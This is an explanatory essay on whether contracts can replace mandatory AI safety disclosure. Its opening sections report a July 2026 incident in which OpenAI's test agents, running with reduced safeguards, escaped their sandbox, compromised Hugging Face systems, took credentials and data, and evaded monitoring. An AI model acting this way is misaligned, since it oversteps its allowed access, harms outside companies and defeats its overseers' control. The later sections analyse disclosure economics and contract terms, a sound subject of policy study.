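# Whether private contracts can substitute for mandatory disclosure of AI safety information

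## What is AI safety information, who holds it, and how can it change hands?

AI safety information consists of facts about an AI system's dangerous capabilities, weaknesses, incidents and safeguards that would change what someone does about its risks. Most of it comes from developers, the companies that train AI models. Customers, independent testers, governments and people who have never dealt with the developer may need some of it. A developer can agree to share it, usually in a contract, or a law can require the developer to disclose it. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require some disclosure, and it is an open question how far private agreements could replace them.

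### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could hack. It ran them as agents, which use software tools to work through long tasks without step-by-step instructions. The testers had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and they kept the agents in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to have no open route to the internet. The agents escaped, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for material that would help them pass the test. They obtained credentials and some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research model that it never intended to release, and a smaller part to a version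 of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it sells, with reduced safeguards.

People inside OpenAI had seen signs of trouble for weeks. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and also saw forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff on call traced the activity to the hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after a software service in the test environment had failed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders took the service offline, and the next day OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the software, about the flaw. Testing resumed on 7 July. There may also have been earlier warnings. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a New York Times report that two employees had told executives that the company was not monitoring its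 newest models properly during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move quickly to keep releases on time.

Hugging Face, meanwhile, knew only what had happened on its own systems. It detected and stopped the intrusion without help and announced it on 16 July. On 17 July OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the breach had affected its data. On 19 July, after a new alert, OpenAI's staff re-examined the hacking test. The next day they asked Hugging Face about credentials the agents had collected. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its clean-up, and the companies realised that they were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. A week later OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had also used accounts on four other services, and that it was notifying the owners.

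The law clearly required little of this disclosure. The United States has no general duty to report dangerous behaviour by an AI model (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). Existing duties apply only when another condition is met, such as the exposure of personal data or an event material to a public company's investors. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) concludes that the breach arguably fell outside the state laws of California, New York and Illinois, mainly because it injured nobody and its link to a future catastrophe was hard to establish. In August, an official of the California emergency office that receives such reports told legislators that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

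The rules may be different in Europe. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act made the incident reportable, and OpenAI did inform the AI Office, the EU body that supervises general-purpose models. But lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*), and the Office could not enforce these duties until 2 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In early December the EU was still assessing OpenAI's replies to its questions, and formal investigations could open that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

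### Five kinds of safety information

Kinds of AI safety information differ in who produces them, who could use them, and what the producer would lose by sharing them.

**Capability test results** are the information OpenAI was seeking in July. Its benchmark, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. Developers produce most such results, though government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute test some models themselves. People who defend computer networks, among others, could act on the results, because they need to know what an attacker with such a model could do. Publishing a high score shows rivals where the developer stands and may attract regulation, but it is also good advertising, so developers publish some results voluntarily. They have the least incentive to do so for models they do not plan to sell, such as the one that did most of the damage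 in July.

**Known weaknesses** are flaws in a model's safeguards or in the systems around it. Publishing a flaw widely can do harm, because attackers can use it until someone repairs it. The right recipient is often a single company. OpenAI told JFrog privately, for example, because JFrog could write the patch. A developer may have little reason to disclose weaknesses in its own procedures. If the two employees were right about poor monitoring, the facts they reported would have mattered to a regulator, or to a business deciding how far to trust OpenAI's testing. But revealing them would have caused OpenAI delay and embarrassment and brought it little benefit.

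A developer may not hold all the information about an **incident**. In July OpenAI had records of what its agents had done and Hugging Face had records of what somebody had done to its servers, but neither company could explain much from its own records until they compared them. Other potential victims, regulators and rival developers running similar tests could act on a report of this kind. How a company classifies the event also matters, because a clause or statute that covered only "security incidents" would catch some such events and miss others. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes how the company first treated the breach primarily as a security matter and later came to see it as a case of misalignment, in which models pursue a task by means that their developer did not intend.

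Reporting an incident can harm the company that reports it. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and then refused to give details of the full set. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). No court has tested the allegations, but they fit Arnold and Llerena's warning that, where reporting is voluntary, companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than companies that keep quiet. A company's silence is therefore poor evidence of safety, and in September Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the takeover of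 a German website in May, an incident that the company had not made public.

**Internal use** covers what a developer does with its models before release, or without ever releasing them. Outsiders can rarely observe it. Arnold and Llerena expect the models that developers use internally to be more capable than those on the market, and sometimes to run with fewer safeguards. Only a few OpenAI staff had access to the research model behind most of the July attack. No customer was buying it, so none had an obvious reason to ask about it. Governments are the most likely to use information about internal use, particularly where national security is at stake. Disclosing it could expose the developer's research plans to competitors.

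Finally, a **risk assessment** draws on the other four to judge how likely a model is to cause serious harm and whether the safeguards suffice. Developers write most risk assessments, sometimes with help from outside evaluators, which are organisations that independently test models or review safety evidence. Regulators, insurers and businesses choosing a model could all use one. But a written finding of danger can become evidence in a lawsuit against the company that wrote it. Arnold and Llerena point out that if a duty to report applies only when a company carries out an assessment, and no rule sets a minimum standard for assessments, the company has a reason to do fewer or less thorough ones.

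### Rights to know, to withhold and to publish

Control over a fact consists of several rights, which different people can hold. One person may have a right to know the fact, and another may have a right to withhold it. The right to publish it is separate, since many people learn things they are not allowed to repeat.

California's reporting law separates disclosure to the state from disclosure to the public. The state's emergency office is entitled to know about certain incidents. Developers can also use a confidential channel, described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, to send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The public has no such right. The text of the law on CounselStack exempts these reports from public-records requests, although officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal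 government.

Where no statute or contract applies, the developer usually has the right to withhold or publish safety information. It needs no special legal grant, because the logs, test results and models are on its own computers and it decides who may see them. Researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research could investigate the July incident because OpenAI gave them access, and they accepted limits on the questions they would examine. Confidentiality duties can also bind employees, and trade-secret law can protect a company against people who take its secrets improperly.

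This control has limits. Hugging Face had its own records and could publish what they showed without permission, so the public learned of the attack five days before OpenAI's announcement. Insiders can also leak information, and journalists can uncover it. A prosecutor can issue subpoenas, though the Attorney General alleges that his subpoenas produced little beyond public material, some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A legal right to information may be worth little, at least for a time, when the other side holds all the records and resists handing them over.

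This separation is useful in bargaining because a developer can sell or give away access and still decide what is published. An evaluator can accept limits on what it examines in return for the right to publish its findings. A law can also reassign one entitlement and leave the rest open to negotiation.

### What contracts and laws can do

Contracts move safety information through several common kinds of clause. A warranty is a promise that a statement is true, such as that the seller knows of no serious weakness beyond those it has listed. If the statement proves false, the buyer can claim compensation. A notice duty requires one side to tell the other about specified events within a set time. Audit and access rights let the other side check for itself, which matters when it has little reason to take the developer's word. Confidentiality clauses restrict what the recipient may pass on. They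 can keep information from the public, but a developer will often show more to someone who has promised not to share it.

Mandatory disclosure, a legal duty to give information regardless of what the parties agree, comes in several forms. A law can require a company to publish information, to report it to a regulator (which suits facts that would help attackers), or to notify particular people, such as its trading partners or those affected by an event. All 50 US states, for example, require companies to notify people when certain personal data leaks. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, can also use rules against deception to pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its systems. But Merken and Scarcella note that a company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to announce it.

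The main difference is who can rely on the promise. A contract ordinarily serves the people who signed it, and Hugging Face had no part in arranging the testing or setting its terms. OpenAI was Hugging Face's customer, but a hosting agreement is unlikely to include a promise about experiments in the customer's laboratory. The clean-up at Hugging Face was an externality, a cost that fell on someone outside the arrangement and so was not included in anyone's price. A developer deciding whether to pause or test for another week therefore has no price to weigh for the damage it might do to an outside company.

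Hugging Face could in principle have bargained for a warning before the attack, but transaction costs were an obstacle. These are the costs of finding the other party, negotiating, checking performance and enforcing the deal. Hugging Face would have had to learn that such tests were going on, then reach similar agreements with every developer whose agents might find its servers. OpenAI would have had a harder task, because its agents could have ended up on almost any system connected to the internet. These costs fell sharply after the attack, when there was one known victim and soon one known source. The two firms were exchanging evidence within a day of the second alert, but by then a warning could no longer prevent the breach.

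### When a contract substitutes for a law

A contract substitutes for a disclosure law only if it gets complete information to those who can act on it, in time for them to act and in a form they can check. A public document can fail this test because it comes too late or because readers cannot verify it.

The July disclosures, nearly all voluntary under American law, had mixed results on this test. JFrog heard about the first flaw within a day of its discovery, though the agents soon found another. Hugging Face learned the source of the attack a week after the intrusion had ended, which helped the investigation but was too late for prevention. The public had an outline the day after OpenAI made the connection, but the July statements did not mention the signals from May and June, which OpenAI described only in its later technical report. Outside investigators examined the agents' behaviour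 from 26 June to 13 July but agreed, Mission Local reports, not to investigate how well the company had responded. It is hard to say how a stricter law would have done, since none applied. A duty to report the June alert might have brought in someone with the authority to halt the testing, or it might have produced only a brief notice to a state agency.

Contracts can also supplement a disclosure law. Some fill gaps in the law. For example, if a statute covers only catastrophic incidents, a cautious customer can negotiate for notice of lesser ones. Other contracts help carry out the law. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required leading developers to undergo yearly outside audits. Under the bill, OpenAI would still have needed an agreement with its auditor about access, confidentiality and fees. That agreement might have looked much like one for a voluntary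 investigation, but OpenAI could not have refused to have an auditor.

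## Why might bargaining put safety information in the right hands without a law?

Economists offer two main reasons to expect developers to share safety information without a law requiring it. If a customer values the information more than the developer values secrecy, the customer can buy it. And if a developer keeps quiet, customers can assume the worst, which gives any developer with better news a reason to share it. Both arguments follow from their assumptions, and the dispute is over how closely the AI market fits those assumptions.

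### Buying the right to know

The idea that people can resolve a harm by bargaining goes back to Ronald Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), which deals with smoke, noise and straying cattle. Most economists at the time thought a business that harms its neighbours should pay compensation or a tax. Coase objected that such harm is reciprocal, because protecting a farmer's crops from a neighbour's cattle means producing less meat. He argued that the aim should be to avoid the greater loss.

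In his example, a cattle-raiser who adds a third steer to his herd destroys another $3 of the farmer's crops each year. If the law makes him liable, he must pay the farmer $3 in compensation. If it does not, the farmer will pay him up to $3 to stay at two steers, and he gives up that money by keeping the third. The third steer costs him $3 either way, so he makes the same choice. The law determines who pays whom, but it does not affect the size of the herd as long as bargaining is free.

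The same reasoning applies to information. Suppose a developer has tested how easily outsiders can trick its model into leaking data. A deployer, a business that builds the model into its own product, would gain 10 by using the result to choose safeguards. Revealing the result would cost the developer 4 in staff time and help to its rivals. Sharing it would therefore create a net gain of 6.

If the developer has the right to withhold the result, the deployer can buy it for any price between 4 and 10. At a price of 7, each company ends up 3 better off. If the deployer instead has a right to know, the developer could offer to pay it to waive that right, but the developer would pay at most 4 and the deployer would want at least 10. So the developer discloses the result and loses 4, while the deployer gains 10. In both cases the deployer learns the result and the two companies together gain 6.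 The information entitlement (the legal right to know or to withhold) affects only how they divide that gain.

Bargaining can also keep information private when sharing it would be wasteful. Suppose the deployer has a right to know a result that is worth only 3 to it but would cost the developer 4 to share. The developer could pay the deployer between 3 and 4 to waive the right, and both would be better off. This works only if the right is a default rule, which the parties can agree to change. Under a mandatory rule, which applies whatever they agree, the developer would have to spend 4 to give the deployer something worth 3.

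Later economists called Coase's result the Coase theorem, though Medema (2020) points out in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* that Coase did not intend it as a theorem or regard it as his central insight. Free bargaining alone does not guarantee the result. According to Lü (2025), in *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz showed that the outcome is the same whoever holds the right at the start only if what people would pay for something does not depend on their wealth. For example, a start-up with 3 in the bank cannot buy a safety result that the developer will not sell for less than 4, but it would get that result if the law gave it a right to know.

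### When a deal costs more than it gains

Coase then dropped the assumption that bargaining costs nothing, which he called very unrealistic. Suppose a deal in the AI example would still create a gain of 6, but the transaction costs, from first contact to checking that both sides keep their word, come to 7. If the developer starts with the right to withhold, the companies make no deal and the deployer never sees the result, whereas a deployer that starts with a right to know, and can use it for free, gets the result without a deal. The starting entitlement now decides whether the deployer sees the result, and giving it to the developer loses the gain of 6. In *AI at Your Side*, Galiani gets the same reversal in a version of the cattle story where a bargain would save $150 but cost $200 to strike.

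A right to know can also cause a loss. When a result is worth 3 and costs 4 to reveal, the developer would like to buy its way out of disclosing, but bargaining costs 7, which is more than any deal would save. It therefore discloses at a net loss of 1. A lawmaker who cannot tell the two sorts of result apart has to compare a possible loss of 6 without a right to know with a possible loss of 1 with one. On these numbers, a right to know does better if more than one result in seven is worth more than it costs to reveal. Real numbers could easily reverse that, since publishing an unrepaired flaw, for example, might do far more damage than it prevents.

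Coase believed that economists overrated regulation, but he accepted that it could improve matters, particularly where a harm affects many people and bargaining is expensive. He advised comparing the alternatives, including doing nothing, case by case, because "all solutions have costs". In one of his examples, retold by Galiani, a factory's smoke does $100 of damage a year. The factory could prevent the damage for $90, while the neighbours could avoid it for $40. A $100 tax makes the factory spend the $90, even though the neighbours' solution is cheaper. An AI disclosure law could be wasteful in the same way if it forced a developer to document every weakness when deployers could protect themselves more cheaply, perhaps by limiting which files a model can open.

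Another of Coase's alternatives is to put both activities inside one firm, where a manager's decision replaces the bargain. A company that trains and deploys its own model can pass a test result from one team to the other without a contract. But managing a large firm also has costs, and information can stall inside it, as the June alert did at OpenAI.

Johnsen, in *A Coasean Approach to Cost-Benefit Analysis*, derives a test for regulators from Coase's reasoning. When companies bargain directly with each other and face competition, a new rule passes only if it will probably lower their transaction costs. A standard format for safety tests might pass. If it cut the cost of the deal in the example from 7 to 5, the companies would trade without any duty to disclose and keep a gain of 1. Johnsen leaves aside cases where transaction costs rule out bargaining altogether, as they usually do for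 bystanders.

Another weakness of the example is that it assumes the deployer knows the result is worth 10 before seeing it. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that a buyer cannot value information without seeing it, and has no need to pay after seeing it. The deployer can partly avoid this problem by paying for the test before anybody knows the result. It can also learn something from a refusal.

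### Reading silence as bad news

Buyers can learn a lot from a seller's silence. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller with a closed box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller can state the number or say nothing, but cannot lie. If he says the box holds at least six apples, a rational buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so and charged more. If he says nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached a similar result for a salesman who can hide facts but cannot misstate them. The buyer does best by adopting "extreme skepticism", and the salesman then does best by revealing everything.

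Economists call the process unravelling. Suppose five developers each sell one model, and buyers would value the models at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 if they knew how safe each one was. Each developer knows its own model's value and can prove it for free. Buyers know only the range of values, so they pay the same price for every model whose developer stays silent, which is the average value of those models.

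| Values of the undisclosed models | Price of an undisclosed model | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 6 | The developers at 8 and 10 |
| 2, 4, 6 | 4 | The developer at 6 |
| 2, 4 | 3 | The developer at 4 |
| 2 | 2 | Nobody |

The developer with the worst model stays silent, but buyers can infer its quality because every developer with a better model has disclosed. Grossman concluded that a law compelling disclosure adds nothing where proof is free and lying is illegal. His argument does not depend on competition, since a monopolist's customers can draw the same kind of inference from its silence. That matters for frontier AI, where only a few developers make the most capable models.

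The result depends on several conditions, all of which are hard to meet in the AI market. One is that buyers can check what sellers tell them. In Grossman's examples, a doctor can usefully disclose how many malpractice suits he faces, but patients have no way to verify a claim that he is the best ulcer doctor in the world. Similarly, a developer can prove a model's score on a test that others can repeat, but not that the model is safe. For qualities that are hard to check, Grossman turned to warranties. Few buyers can judge how well a car was built, but anyone can see whether it breaks down, so a maker of good cars can offer a full warranty, and buyers will suspect a maker who offers less. A developer could likewise promise to pay for specified incidents. But Grossman assumed that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the seller's quality. The chance of an AI incident also depends on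 what the deployer does with the model, so even a developer with a good model has reason to limit its promise.

Buyers must also interpret silence correctly. Milgrom's sceptical buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, but buyers of AI often cannot. Few people outside OpenAI knew that the research model behind most of the July attack existed, so few could have drawn any conclusion from the company's silence about it. Even a buyer who knows about a test may not know whether it produced a clear answer. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose tests are occasionally inconclusive, so silence might mean a bad result or no result. Suppose half of all models are worth 10, half are worth 2, and a third of tests are inconclusive. Developers with good results disclose them. The silent group then contains equal numbers of models with inconclusive tests,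 worth 6 on average, and models with bad results, worth 2. Buyers cannot tell them apart and pay 4 for each, so a developer with a bad result gets twice what its model is worth.

The last condition is that disclosure must be cheap. If proving a model's value costs each of the five developers 3.5, the process stops early. Buyers pay 6 when every developer is silent, so the developer whose model is worth 10 discloses and keeps 6.5 after costs. The other four models are worth 5 on average, so buyers now pay 5 for each of them. The developer whose model is worth 8 would keep only 4.5 by disclosing, so it stays silent, and buyers cannot distinguish its model from the one worth 2.

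A cost does not always have this effect. At a cost of 0.5, all but the worst of the five would still disclose. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) show in *Random Disclosure Costs* that full disclosure remains possible exactly when proving its value never leaves a seller worse off than being taken for the worst on the market. They also show that the same costs can support more than one outcome. In the example with a cost of 3.5, if buyers expect the developer at 8 to disclose as well, they will pay a silent developer only 4, so the developer at 8 does better by disclosing and getting 4.5. They argue that where several outcomes are possible, the one with the least disclosure is the most plausible, because buyers then pay silent sellers more.

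Their main addition is to let the cost of disclosure vary from seller to seller and to assume that only the seller knows it. A good seller may then stay silent because its cost is high, and buyers may think a bad seller is silent for the same reason. If the average cost is low, or if products differ widely in value, more uncertainty about costs means less disclosure. They fitted the model to managers' forecasts of their own companies' earnings and estimated that costs were high on average and varied a good deal. Many of the forecasts contained bad news, which a model with one fixed cost cannot explain. AI developers' disclosure costs probably vary at least as much. One developer may keep a test result secret because it would help attackers, and another because it would help a plaintiff, and a customer cannot easily tell the two apart.

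### A market for lemons, with AI systems

In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026), Erlei, Cau and colleagues tested how people use partial information about AI systems. The title alludes to the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers cannot tell good used cars from bad ones and owners of good cars stop selling. The researchers recruited 330 people online and gave each 30 decisions, such as whether a hotel review was genuine or a skin lesion cancerous. Participants could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. A good system was right 90% of the time and a lemon 15%. Each right answer earned 30 coins, worth about ten US cents.

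Some groups saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy label, but this was partial disclosure. A low label always meant a lemon, but a third of the lemons had high labels. The researchers also varied how many of the ten systems were lemons, and the labels worked best when few were.

| Lemons among the ten systems | Chance that a system with a high label was good | Extra coins per ten decisions with labels |
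|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 in 8 | 36.4 |
| 6 | 2 in 3 | 23.8 |
| 9 | 1 in 4 | 8.0 (not statistically significant) |

With three lemons, the labels led to a little over one extra right answer in ten. They helped people choose better systems but had no clear effect on how often people delegated. People without labels learned surprisingly little from experience. After 30 rounds of feedback, they still delegated too little when lemons were rare and too much when lemons were common.

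Another 30 participants faced nine lemons with full disclosure, which also showed each system's data quality and so identified the one good system. They earned 91.4 more coins per ten decisions than people who saw only names. But they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions and lost about a fifth of their potential earnings by making the rest themselves.

The experiment tests how well buyers use what they learn, but it does not test unravelling, because the researchers, rather than the simulated sellers, decided what to disclose. Participants used a simple label well but did not make full use of complete information. This limits what any disclosure can achieve, whether it comes from a contract or a law. Participants also found out at once whether an answer was right. A company choosing a model may employ experts, but because serious safety failures are rare, it could go years without learning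 that it chose badly.

Reviewing earlier research, Erlei and colleagues report that unravelling is often incomplete in practice. Sellers delay or bury bad news and make products harder to compare. When nutrition labels are voluntary, makers of healthier foods tend to disclose and makers of less healthy ones often do not. Mandatory labels shift demand by making the bad attributes visible. Most of this evidence concerns products much simpler than AI models.

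### Would a duty to disclose discourage testing?

Even if silence persists, a legal duty to disclose may discourage people from looking for information they would have to give away. The legal scholar Anthony Kronman made this argument in *Mistake, Disclosure, Information, and the Law of Contracts* (1978). He discussed a New Orleans merchant who learned in 1815 that the war between Britain and the United States had ended, and bought tobacco before the seller heard the news and the price jumped. Kronman defended a right to stay silent for people who deliberately invest in finding things out, since the chance of profit makes them search. He saw less reason to protect facts that people come across by accident, because a duty to reveal those doesn't discourage searching.

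In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), the economist Steven Shavell showed that the argument that mandatory disclosure discourages people from gathering information is much stronger for buyers than for sellers. A buyer who must reveal that a piece of land holds oil will have to pay for the oil, so he has no reason to survey the land. A seller still has a reason to survey, because he can raise the price if he finds oil.

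AI developers are sellers, and whether they must disclose test results affects how much reason they have to test. Suppose a model is equally likely to be sound, and worth 10 to a deployer, or flawed, and worth 2. A deployer who knows about the flaw can work around it and get 4. An untested model sells for the average, 6. If the developer must disclose what it finds, a tested model sells for 10 or 4, an average of 7. The developer will therefore test if testing costs less than 1, which is what the knowledge is worth to the two companies together. If the developer may hide a bad result, and buyers take silence to mean that it has not tested, it earns 10 or 6, an average of 8. It will then spend up to 2 on testing, more than the knowledge is worth, and the deployer will never hear about the flaw.

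If lawsuits and regulators cost the developer another 3 when it admits the flaw, testing with a duty to disclose brings in 10 or 1, an average of 5.5. That is less than the 6 it would get without testing, so the developer will not test even if the test is free. Arnold and Llerena identified this problem in reporting rules that apply only to companies that carry out assessments. Lawmakers could require tests as well as disclosure, or limit how far courts may use a disclosed result against the company.

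The incentive argument is weaker where information prevents harm. The tobacco seller lost money when the merchant kept quiet, but nobody was hurt. If a developer keeps quiet about a dangerous flaw, people may be injured, and the profit from secrecy rewards concealment more than research. A duty to disclose may not discourage much testing either. Discussing a seller who knew his house had termites, Kronman similarly argued that homeowners have their own reasons to look for termites, even if they must tell buyers what they find. Developers likewise have to test their models to improve and sell them. The incentive argument is stronger for independent researchers who make a living by finding flaws in other companies' models. If the law made them hand over their findings for free, many would probably find other work.

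### Contracts instead of lawsuits

Some recent writers want to rely on contracts much more for AI. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, the policy writer Dean Ball considers who should pay when an AI system causes harm. He expects American courts to extend tort law, under which injured people can sue even if they have no contract with the company that harmed them. He thinks this would slow innovation and compensate people unpredictably, with a lucky few getting paid and many others getting nothing.

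Ball suggests that AI systems could instead negotiate a contract for each commercial use of an AI agent, with terms that depend on the risk. A developer might promise a florist generous compensation if the agent made a mistake, but accept much less of the risk for a hospital. The contract could also provide for payments to people who did not sign it. Lawmakers could set minimum terms, as they do for insurance, and developers that took part would get protection from tort claims.

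One reader objected in a comment that the hardest liability cases concern people who were injured by a careless developer and have no contract with it. Ball's optional payments to third parties answer this only in part, because the injured person has no say in the amount and under the shield may lose the right to sue. Ball himself excludes catastrophic risks from the scheme. He thinks that managers tend to put such extreme losses out of mind, so that liability gives them little reason to prevent them. (He has also proposed private certification of developers, which would combine law and contract.)

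Although Ball would let contracts replace much of tort law, he says that the contract system would probably need minimum transparency requirements for developers. These would cover a model's training, reliability, security and test results, so that customers can judge what they are buying. He does not rely on contracts to produce these basic facts, which the parties need before they can agree on a price.

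### Could AI agents make bargaining cheap?

Séb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind and writes in a personal capacity, argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that societies have relied on blunt regulation because people could not easily find each other, state their terms and enforce a deal. He expects AI agents to change that. Each person would have an agent that knows their preferences and negotiates for them all day. If a child on a street has asthma, the family's agent could quote a price to any diesel truck that wants to pass, and the truck's agent would pay or take another route. If a factory planned to pollute more, the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost instantly and name a collective price. Automated escrow, which holds the money until both sides perform, and records of past conduct would handle most enforcement.

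The proposal could make possible many deals for safety information that companies now find too expensive. If agents cut the transaction cost in the earlier example from 7 to 1, the deployer and the developer would trade and keep a gain of 5. A small business could use agents to request and compare test results from dozens of developers, which today would take a team of lawyers and engineers. A company like Hugging Face might even seek promises of early warning from every large developer.

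Krier acknowledges that Coase's result is a benchmark and that real bargaining meets many obstacles. One of them, which he takes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, is that people with political power cannot credibly promise not to abuse it later. Galiani objects that although AI is already making contracts cheaper to draft and monitor, cheaper bargaining does not settle who holds the rights. Until a court or legislature decides whether a deployer has a right to know, its agent can only make an offer, and the developer's agent can refuse. Galiani also cites work by Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen (1981) showing that agreements among three or more parties can break down even when bargaining costs nothing. Whatever two of them agree to pay the third, the third can offer one of them a better private deal, and the wider agreement collapses.

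Safety information also differs from the harms in Krier's examples because the people affected may not know there is anything to bargain over. The family with the asthmatic child knows about diesel fumes and can put a price on avoiding them. In June 2026 Hugging Face did not know that OpenAI was running agents that might break into its servers, and a negotiating agent would not have known either. Such an agent could ask every developer a general question about dangerous tests, but it would depend on them to answer truthfully and could not easily check their answers about experiments on their own computers.

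## What do AI companies' commercial contracts say about safety information today?

The leading developers' standard contracts entitle deployers to very little safety information. Deployers should be the easiest case for bargaining, since they know which developer they are dealing with and already have a contract with it, so they would only need to ask for another clause. Developers will tell deployers about a breach that exposes their personal data, largely because privacy law requires it, but deployers have no right to be told that a model has behaved dangerously. Some larger buyers have begun to ask for more, though their contracts are mostly private.

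### How AI contracts differ from other software contracts

The broadest comparison is Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, published by Stanford's CodeX centre. It compares a sample of AI vendors' contracts with contracts for ordinary online software, using data from TermScout, a company that rates how fair technology contracts are.

| Term in the contract | AI vendors | Ordinary online software |
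|---|---|---|
| Cap on the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Warranty that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Commitment to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Vendor may use customer data for more than providing the service | 92% | 63% |

None of these figures measures safety disclosure directly. The documentation warranty comes closest, because a vendor's documentation may describe a model's known limits. A commitment to obey the law can also help, because if a developer fails to tell its customers something a statute requires, a customer with this commitment can claim breach of contract without waiting for a regulator to act. Liability caps limit what a customer can recover if the vendor breaks either promise, but they are nearly as common in ordinary software contracts as in AI contracts.

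The figures are only a rough guide. Mack drew on a database of thousands of IT services agreements but does not give the number of AI contracts in the sample or their dates. An "AI vendor" could be a start-up selling a chatbot to law firms, so the percentages may not describe the few companies that train frontier models.

Bloomberg Law's *AI’s Risks Fly Under Contract Drafters’ Radar* (2026) reports on a search of more than 670 publicly filed technology services and development agreements signed since the start of 2023. Terms dealing specifically with AI were rare. But many of these agreements may have had little to do with AI, and public filings are an unrepresentative sample. US securities rules require public companies to file material contracts, but mostly exempt those made in the ordinary course of business and let companies redact some sensitive terms. A bank's subscription to an AI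 model, for example, would usually not be filed. The search is therefore better evidence of how slowly lawyers have adapted large technology deals to AI than of what developers tell their customers.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise business customers

The developers' own terms are more informative. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* govern business use of its Claude models, and OpenAI has a similar services agreement. This section discusses Anthropic's terms as they stood in late November 2026 and the May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement. A newer OpenAI version took effect in January 2026, and extracts published by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms, show that it kept at least some of the clauses below. Anthropic supplements its terms with a *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) on personal data, and OpenAI has a counterpart (2025).

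| What a customer might want | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of incidents | Personal data breaches only, within 48 hours | Personal data breaches only, "without undue delay" |
| Safety test results | No promise | No promise |
| Notice of changes to a model | No promise | Only if an update materially reduces functionality |
| Audit rights | Security audit reports, and audits of data protection | Security audit reports, and audits of data protection |

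The **incident** clauses apply when a security breach exposes, alters or destroys personal data that the customer submitted. If a model deceived its testers or helped someone attack a hospital, neither company would have to notify its customers under these terms. OpenAI's customers had no contractual right to be told about the 27 June alert, because it did not concern a leak of their data.

OpenAI's clause on **changes** is also narrow. When an update materially reduces what the service can do, OpenAI must tell the customer, who then has five business days to give 30 days' notice of leaving. An update that made a model better at hacking, or easier to trick, would not count. Customers may also leave if OpenAI materially weakens its security measures, but they must act within five business days of the update. The clause does not require OpenAI to announce such an update, so a customer could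 lose the right to leave before learning that it had one. Google's terms for its Gemini models, in an extract from ConductAtlas, let the company add or remove features, but promise advance notice only when Google discontinues a service, and only "where reasonably possible".

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises customers any test results, though developers do publish some, often in long safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic sells its services "as is", and its terms and the documents they incorporate are the entire agreement with the customer. The terms do not list safety reports among those documents. A customer misled by a safety report would therefore struggle to sue for breach of contract, although rules against deception would still apply.

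OpenAI's customers are in a slightly better position. OpenAI warrants that its services will match its documentation in all material respects, and it defines documentation to include what it makes publicly available. A customer could argue that a published safety report is documentation in this sense. An arbitrator might disagree, and even a successful claim would usually be worth little. Both companies exclude most indirect losses, such as lost profits, and cap the rest at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A business that spends $500 a month could ordinarily recover no more than $6,000, however much damage the error caused. (OpenAI lifts the cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct.)

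By TermScout's measures, OpenAI and Anthropic each make one of the two less common promises. OpenAI warrants its documentation, and Anthropic commits to comply with all laws that apply to its services.

The **audit** clauses cover security and privacy. Customers can ask for reports by independent security auditors, which they must keep confidential. Anthropic will also supply a summary of its latest penetration test, in which hired experts try to break into its systems. A customer can do its own audit, generally once a year and at its own expense, but only of how the company handles personal data. Anthropic lets the customer use the results only to check compliance with the addendum or to meet the customer's own regulatory audit requirements. OpenAI treats the results as its confidential information. Under either company's terms, a customer that found a serious problem could not freely warn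 other customers.

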